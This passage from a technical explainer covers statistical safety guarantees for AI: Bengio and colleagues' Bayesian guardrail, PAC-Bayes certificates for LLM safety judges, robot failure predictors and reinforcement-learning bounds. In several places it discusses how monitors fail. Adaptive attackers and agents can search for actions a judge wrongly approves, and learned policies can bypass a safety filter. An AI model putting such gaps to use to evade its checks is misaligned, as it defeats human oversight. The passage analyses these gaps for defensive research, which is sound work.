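All of these bounds require the true theory to have a positive prior probability, which is Cromwell's rule again. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and a prior that allows only two theories, one in which the coin favours heads and one in which it favours tails by the same amount. As the tosses continue, the posterior swings infinitely often between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

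They also describe a partial substitute for cases where the true theory isn't on the list. With independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This doesn't restore the bound on harm, because the theory that predicts best overall may be badly wrong about rare harms. If harm occurs once in a thousand cases, a theory that puts it at one in a million loses only 0.006 nats per observation. The posterior will favor that theory over a rival with the right harm rate if the rival's other predictions are worse by 0.01 nats per observation, and the guardrail will then rely on a theory that understates harm a thousandfold.

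*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that nobody can independently check that the list contains a correct theory of the world, as the guarantee requires. Checking this would amount to verifying that the system understands the world well enough, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its rule against work written with language models.

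The chain can't confirm the requirement from its data, as the objection says, but it may be able to meet the requirement anyway. A very broad prior may include the truth without anyone knowing which theory it is, and Bengio describes the results as assuming "a sufficiently broad prior". However, a broader prior gives each theory a smaller share of the probability. Since the chain doesn't know P*, it can only choose α and accept that the guarantee covers only truths with a prior probability above α/δ. Lowering α covers more truths but also keeps more false alarms on the list. One of these might be the theory that any answer a pharmacist can't follow is harmful, which would fit the records perfectly if the pharmacist had followed every answer so far.

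Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the risk of excessive caution and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. On the prior, they hope for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, so that no single theory would have to describe the whole world correctly. They haven't proved such bounds.

The theorems also assume that the guardrail can calculate the posterior exactly, as it could with 1,024 theories. In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), one of the paper's co-authors agrees that obtaining such a calculator is the hard part, and describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. In practice a neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and the chain would have to test that network on samples. Finding no errors in 1,000 cases would limit the network's error rate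 to 0.003 for cases of the same kind. But an agent that searches for actions the network wrongly approves will produce cases of a different kind, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem.

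## Choosing a prior that gives safe hypotheses more weight

The pharmacy chain can use any prior that it fixes before seeing the marks it will use to compute the bound. But it can't assign the safe set S a prior probability of 0.5 directly, because it doesn't know which policies are in S. To raise P(S), it needs information from a source other than those marks about which policies are likely to be safe.

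Bad information makes the bound worse, because prior probabilities add up to 1 and a prior that favours some policies takes probability away from others. If the chain raises P(S) from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, the KL term falls by 6.9 nats. If bad information leads it to lower P(S) to 10⁻⁹ instead, the term rises by 6.9 nats, although the bound is still valid. A chain that can't decide between two priors can use an even mixture of them. The mixture gives every policy at least half the probability that the better prior gives it, so the KL term is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, larger than with the better prior. With 2,000 clean cases, that adds less than 0.0004 to the limit on the risk.

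### Spending part of the sample on the prior

Suppose P(S) is 10⁻⁶ and the chain has 2,000 marked answers, none of them harmful. If the posterior puts all its weight on S, the formula for a clean record gives a limit of 0.0106 with 95% confidence. The chain could instead use the first 1,000 marks to build a new prior and compute the bound from the other 1,000. If the new prior gives S a probability of 0.5, the KL divergence falls from 13.8 nats to 0.7, and the limit falls to 0.0078 even though n has halved.

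If P(S) starts at 0.01, the same split raises the limit from 0.0060 with all 2,000 cases to 0.0078, because the chain gives up 1,000 cases to reduce the KL term by 3.9 nats. When P(S) starts above about 0.0011, using half of this sample to choose the prior can't lower the limit, even if it raises P(S) to 1.

An obvious choice for the new prior is the old one conditioned on a clean record in the first half. Let A be the set of policies with a clean record in the first half, and B the set with a clean record in both halves. The KL cost of B under the old prior has two parts:

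ln(1/P(B)) = ln(1/P(A)) + ln(P(A)/P(B)).

The split removes the first part, but the chain then has to divide what remains by 1,000 instead of 2,000.

How much P(S) rises depends on the other policies. If they all have a risk of about 0.014, 1,000 clean cases reduce their weight by a factor of about a million and raise P(S) from 10⁻⁶ to roughly 0.5. But in an earlier example, 0.001 of the prior was on policies with a risk of 0.002. Many of those have a clean record on 1,000 cases, so S gets less than 1% of the new prior. The posterior conditioned on a clean record in all 2,000 cases has a KL divergence of 10.9 nats from the old prior and 2.0 nats from the new one, and the limit on risk is 0.0091 with either prior.

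Tasdighi and colleagues use a method that lets the early cases count towards the bound as well. With two portions, it starts from

L(Q₂) = [ L(Q₂) − κ L(Q₁) ] + κ L(Q₁),

where Q₁ comes from the first portion, Q₂ may depend on both, and κ is a number below 1. The learner bounds L(Q₁) using an uninformed prior and the whole sample. It then bounds the difference in brackets using the second portion, with Q₁ as the prior. With more portions, it repeats this step and divides δ among the bounds. If there are four portions and κ is always ½, the bound on L(Q₁), which has the least informed prior, enters the final bound with a weight of only ⅛.

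### Starting from a model trained on other data

The prior may depend on any data except the sample used in the bound. The chain can therefore start from a pretrained language model, with the prior centred on that model. The KL cost then measures only how far the chain's own training has moved from it.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses this approach to certify *safety judges*, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. A company might use a judge to block harmful answers from its assistant. Lamb and colleagues start from models that already classify text well and adapt them to a new set of safety rules. They stress that the starting model must be independent of the sample but can depend on the distribution the sample came from. A model that has learned from a million similar conversations is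 therefore a valid starting point, and a better one than a model that hasn't.

If the starting model was trained on the sample itself, the guarantee fails, as it does for any prior chosen after the test. Lamb and colleagues know of no overlap between their test data and the training data of their starting models. But the test data are public, and some are older than the models, so the certificates hold only if the developers kept the test data out of training.

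### Giving short descriptions more weight

A third kind of prior bases each policy's probability on the length of its description. Suppose every policy has a binary description, and no description is the beginning of another. By *Kraft's inequality*, the sum of 2^(−b) over all policies is at most 1, where b is the length of each policy's description in bits. The prior can therefore give a policy with a b-bit description a probability of at least 2^(−b), which makes its KL cost at most b · ln 2 nats.

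The ideal version uses the shortest possible description of each policy, which no program can compute in general. Lamb and colleagues use the size of an actual file instead. The shortest description can't be longer than the file plus a few bits to encode its length, so the file gives an upper limit on the KL cost. For an 80-bit file, encoding the length takes 11 bits.

This prior contains no information about harm. A rule to answer every question is about as short as a rule to refer every question, so the prior gives them similar weight. The bound will be low only if some short rule does well on the sample. Otherwise, the chain's rule will have either a bad record or a long file, and the bound will be high in both cases.

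A description can also be short because it leaves out the starting model. Lamb and colleagues count only the bits needed to turn that model into the adapted judge. The starting model may have 8 billion weights, but they add nothing to the KL term because they were fixed before anyone drew the sample.

### Certificates for safety judges

Lamb and colleagues adapted five judges, each with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families. They tested the judges on four benchmarks, each with between 792 and 300,567 cases for training and certification.

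LoRA, the standard method of adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix. When compressed, these additions take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. On the largest benchmark, even 0.8 million bits comes to 1.8 nats per case. For a judge that gets 15% of the cases wrong, the kl bound on the error rate is then about 0.93, worse than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. Lamb and colleagues count all their LoRA certificates as vacuous.

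A much smaller adaptation fixes the directions in which the weights can move before training, and trains only one number per layer to set how far they move. The largest Llama Guard model has 32 layers, so these numbers take 64 bits at 2 bits each. Each 2-bit code stands for −1, 0 or 1, and the judge multiplies it by a scale to recover the size of the change. Storing a separate 16-bit scale for each layer takes another 512 bits, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues' version, LoRA-GT, uses a single scale for all the layers, which reduces the total to 64 + 16 = 80 bits.

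Eighty bits are 55 nats, or 0.070 nats per case when n is 792. This would add about 0.07 to the limit on the risk for a judge that makes no errors, and more for a judge that makes some. If a judge gets 15% of the 792 cases wrong, the limit would be 0.200 with a KL cost of zero, 0.335 with the 80-bit file, and 0.646 with the 576-bit file. The figures for both files include the bits that state the file's length. The actual certificates also include a few bits for the random seed and the choice of settings.

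| Benchmark | Cases | Certified error, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, standard LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360–0.395 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.087–0.112 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.258–0.305 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.080–0.116 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.178–0.322 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.106–0.118 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169–0.226 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.140–0.146 |

The ranges cover the five judges, and all certificates have 95% confidence. On BeaverTails, the certificates are close to the test errors, so a better theorem could lower them only slightly. On Egida, they are about twice the test errors or more, because the KL cost is large relative to the number of cases (792).

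The best precision for storing the adaptation also depends on the size of the benchmark. Using 4 bits instead of 2 for each of 32 numbers adds 64 bits, or 44 nats, which is 0.056 nats per case on Egida but only 0.00015 on BeaverTails. On average, 2 bits gave the lowest certificates on the two small benchmarks, and 4 bits did on the two large ones, where the rounding errors from using 2 bits raised the certificates more than the extra bits did.

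Judges with short adaptations make more mistakes than judges adapted with standard LoRA. On BeaverTails, their test error is 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher. Lamb and colleagues call the increase generally small, but on Aegis one judge does 16 points worse, and on Egida the error of two judges roughly doubles. A company that chose the judge with the best PAC-Bayes certificate would therefore often deploy a less accurate one.

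They also certify the *Brier loss*, the squared difference between the probability a judge assigns to "unsafe" and the correct label, 1 or 0. This matters to a company that blocks answers when that probability is above a threshold. The certificates are between 0.129 and 0.160 on BeaverTails and between 0.307 and 0.337 on Egida. The Egida certificates aren't informative, since a judge that always reported 50% would have a Brier loss of 0.25.

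### Fresh cases as an alternative

A standard LoRA judge can still get a certificate from fresh cases, with no KL term. On Egida, the smallest judge with standard LoRA got 17 of 196 test cases wrong. After correcting for picking the best of six settings, this gives an upper limit of about 0.16 on its error rate with 95% confidence, less than half the lowest PAC-Bayes certificate on that benchmark.

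Lamb and colleagues make a similar comparison by holding back part of the training data for testing. On the two small benchmarks, the held-out certificates became better than the PAC-Bayes ones when the held-out share reached about 10%. On Aegis, 1% was enough, and on BeaverTails the two kinds of certificate stayed within 0.03 of each other.

With PAC-Bayes, the learner can train on every case and still get a certificate, which matters when labels are scarce. Choosing among many judges after seeing the results also loosens the bound only slightly, because recording a choice among a thousand settings takes 10 bits, or 0.009 nats per case on Egida. But if the chain can get a few hundred more labels, testing on them will usually give a better certificate for a better judge.

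### How far these certificates are from rare catastrophes

The lowest certificate on BeaverTails is 0.169, about 170 million times Yao's target error rate of 10⁻⁹ for high-impact AI. A smaller KL cost wouldn't bring the certificate much closer, because the judge gets about 16% of test cases wrong and a valid bound will rarely be lower than the true error.

Even with a judge that made no errors and needed only an 80-bit adaptation, certifying a risk of 10⁻⁹ would take about 79 billion cases. The labels would have to be just as reliable. Egida's labels are majority votes of five people, and if those votes were wrong once in a thousand cases, a perfect judge would appear to have an error rate of 0.001.

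A judge needn't reach 10⁻⁹ by itself, since it only has to catch the harmful answers that another system produces. If an assistant gave a catastrophic answer once in a million questions and the judge missed 17% of those answers, catastrophic answers would get through at a rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. But the certificate limits the judge's error rate over all cases, counting blocked harmless answers together with missed harmful ones, so it doesn't limit the share of catastrophic answers that the judge misses. If only one answer in a thousand is harmful, a judge with a certified error of 0.169 could miss every harmful answer.

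Lamb and colleagues also restrict their certificates to the system that produced the test cases. A new model, a new system prompt or a different mix of users requires a new certificate, although recertifying an existing judge takes only one pass over newly labelled cases. The answers in Egida come from ten models, and the certificate covers the mixture, not each model separately. Egida consists of attempts to trick models into harmful answers, and a certificate can cover such attacks as long as the test cases include them in the same proportion as real use. But an attacker who adapts to the judge changes that proportion. Lamb and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to judges with more than 8 billion weights.

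### Building a property into the prior

Prior probabilities of zero, which prevented learning in Yao's theorem, can also be useful. If the prior gives no probability to policies that lack some property, no posterior with finite KL divergence can give them any either. For example, the chain could put a program in front of the assistant that sends every question it recognises as being about a child's dose to a pharmacist. If the prior covers only policies with this program in place, so does every posterior that the bound covers, and these questions will go to a pharmacist even if they are of a kind that never came up in the sample.

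Sucker, Fadili and Ochs (2024), in *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, apply this kind of prior to optimisation algorithms, which search for the best solution to a problem by improving a candidate step by step. Engineers usually design these algorithms to work on every problem in a broad class, including problems that never come up in practice. A learner can make an algorithm much faster by tuning it to the problems that do come up, but the tuned algorithm may then fail to converge, or settle on a solution. Sucker and colleagues use the prior to control how much of the convergence guarantee the learner may give up for speed. They also use part of the data to choose a prior that performs well.

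They note that bounds based on the Wasserstein distance, unlike those based on KL divergence, don't restrict the posterior to policies that the prior allows. They count this as an advantage, since a prior may exclude good policies by mistake. But for a property that must never fail, the restriction is the reason to use KL divergence.

Restricting the prior to policies with some property also reduces the KL cost of safe policies, provided every safe policy has the property. If a is the original prior probability of the policies with the property, conditioning on it divides P(S), the prior probability of the safe policies, by a and lowers the KL cost by ln(1/a) nats. For example, with a = 10⁻⁴, P(S) rises from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01, and the KL cost falls from 13.8 nats to 4.6.

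The chain has to know that the policies in the prior have the property, and it can't learn this from the sample. For the program that refers questions about children's doses, somebody has to prove that no answer can bypass it and check that it recognises such questions however customers phrase them. If the property were "never does harm", the prior would put all its weight on S and the chain wouldn't need any marks, but the proof would then have to establish everything the chain wanted to know.

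A small exception in the prior can become a large one in the posterior. Suppose the chain relies on tests, rather than a proof, to conclude that at most one millionth of the prior is on policies that bypass the program. The KL divergence from the prior to a posterior entirely on those policies can be as low as 13.8 nats, so with a clean record on 10,000 cases that posterior would still have a limit of about 0.002. If bypassing the program helps a policy do well in training, the learner may end up with such a posterior. Excluding too much is also a risk. If no safe policy has the property, P(S) is zero, and the valid part of Yao's theorem applies.

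### Predicting a robot's failures

Certificates for robots came earlier than those for language-model judges. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to predict from camera images whether the policy controlling the robot was about to fail. They certified the error rate of this predictor, not the policy itself. They obtained its prior by splitting the data in a similar way to the split above. For a drone, they trained the prior on 10,000 simulated environments and computed the bound from another 10,000.

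With randomly placed obstacles, the drone's policy crashed in 25.3% of environments. The certificate bounded the predictor's error at 0.128, and its error in new simulated environments was 0.101. When Farid and colleagues hid some of the obstacles behind others, the crash rate was 51.4%, the bound was 0.154 and the simulated error was 0.125. On a real drone, the predictor gave a false alarm in one of 15 flights in the first setting and two of 15 in the second, and made no other errors.

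"Safe" here means that the drone doesn't hit an obstacle. The certified error includes both missed crashes and false alarms, so missed crashes can't exceed 12.8% of environments in the first setting. If the drone always stops in time after a warning, its crash rate in similar simulated environments is therefore at most 12.8%. The drone needs about half a second to stop, so the predictor has to warn it at least that early.

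For a robot arm that picks up mugs, one of the certificates was 0.130, but on the real arm the predictor was wrong in 4 of 30 attempts, or 0.133. Thirty attempts are too few to tell these rates apart, so the result isn't evidence against the theorem. In addition, the certificate was for simulated mugs, and Farid and colleagues mention differences between simulation and reality as a possible cause of the discrepancy.

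A small example shows why total error is a poor target when failures are rare. A failure occurs when the sum of two parts exceeds a threshold, and the predictor is given one part but not the other, which is random noise. When failures make up 12.5% of cases, the predictor with the lowest total error never predicts a failure, so it misses all of them and still has an error of just 0.125.

Farid and colleagues therefore prove separate bounds on the share of failures that the predictor misses and the share of successful runs in which it gives a false alarm. The bound on missed failures is closer to what a company would want from a safety judge. But how tight it is depends on the number of failures in the sample, and more successful runs hardly help. If failures are rare, a tester would again need an enormous sample or a way to produce failures on purpose.

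### Certificates for reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a policy takes a series of actions and receives a numerical reward after each. The steps within a run aren't independent, so Farid and colleagues count each complete run as a single case.

In 2025, Tasdighi and colleagues did something similar with simulated walking and running robots. They ran a fully trained policy for a number of episodes and recorded the total rewards that followed from the states it visited. They kept only some of these values, to make them closer to independent, and applied the method with several portions. The certificates were tighter with more portions and for more skilled policies. Because the data are rewards, these certificates concern how well a robot performs its task.

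Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, prove a bound that allows for the dependence within a run. It gives a lower limit on a policy's expected *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting less. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and each further step reduces its weight by a factor γ, the true return averaged over the posterior is, with probability at least 1−δ, at least the estimated return minus

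√( τ · [KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ)] / (T(1−γ²)) ),

for T long runs. The number τ is based on the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps after which the robot's present state gives almost no information about where it started.

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. For a learner with 1,000 runs, a KL divergence of 50 nats and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.6 if τ is 1 (which Zitouni and colleagues treat as the independent case), 16 if τ is 100, and 52 if τ is 1,000. They say the sample size in earlier bounds grew like 1/(1−γ)⁴, a factor of 100 million at γ = 0.99, whereas theirs grows like 1/(1−γ), a factor of 100.

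τ is unknown for a real task, so it is estimated from how quickly the rewards and other measurements become uncorrelated over time. An overestimate loosens the bound but leaves it valid. If the estimate is too low by a factor of 100, the margin is ten times too small and the 95% confidence level is no longer justified. The estimate therefore starts at a cautious value and is never lowered. This is sensible, but the certificate still depends on an estimate that has no guarantee of its own.

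Their learner also moves the prior towards the current posterior during training, which keeps the KL divergence from growing too large. This can be legitimate for the same reason as splitting the sample, provided each bound uses only runs collected after the learner last moved the prior. The algorithm does collect fresh runs every 20,000 steps. But each bound also has its own chance of failing, and a million steps of training involve 50 bounds. For all 50 to hold together with 95% confidence, the learner has to replace ln(1/δ) with ln(50/δ), which adds 3.9 nats to each.

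Zitouni and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots and report useful certificates that tightened during training, within 100,000 steps in one case. They define safety as reliable estimates of performance, not as avoiding obstacles. A robot rewarded only for speed can therefore have an excellent certificate even if it hits people.

Reinforcement learning theory has a similar limitation. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys guarantees that a learned policy's expected reward is, with high probability, within ε of the best possible. If the pharmacy chain rewarded its assistant only for quick answers, the best possible policy might do a great deal of harm, and a policy within ε of it could do just as much. To certify safety with any of these methods, the chain would have to make the reward account for harm or bound the harm separately.
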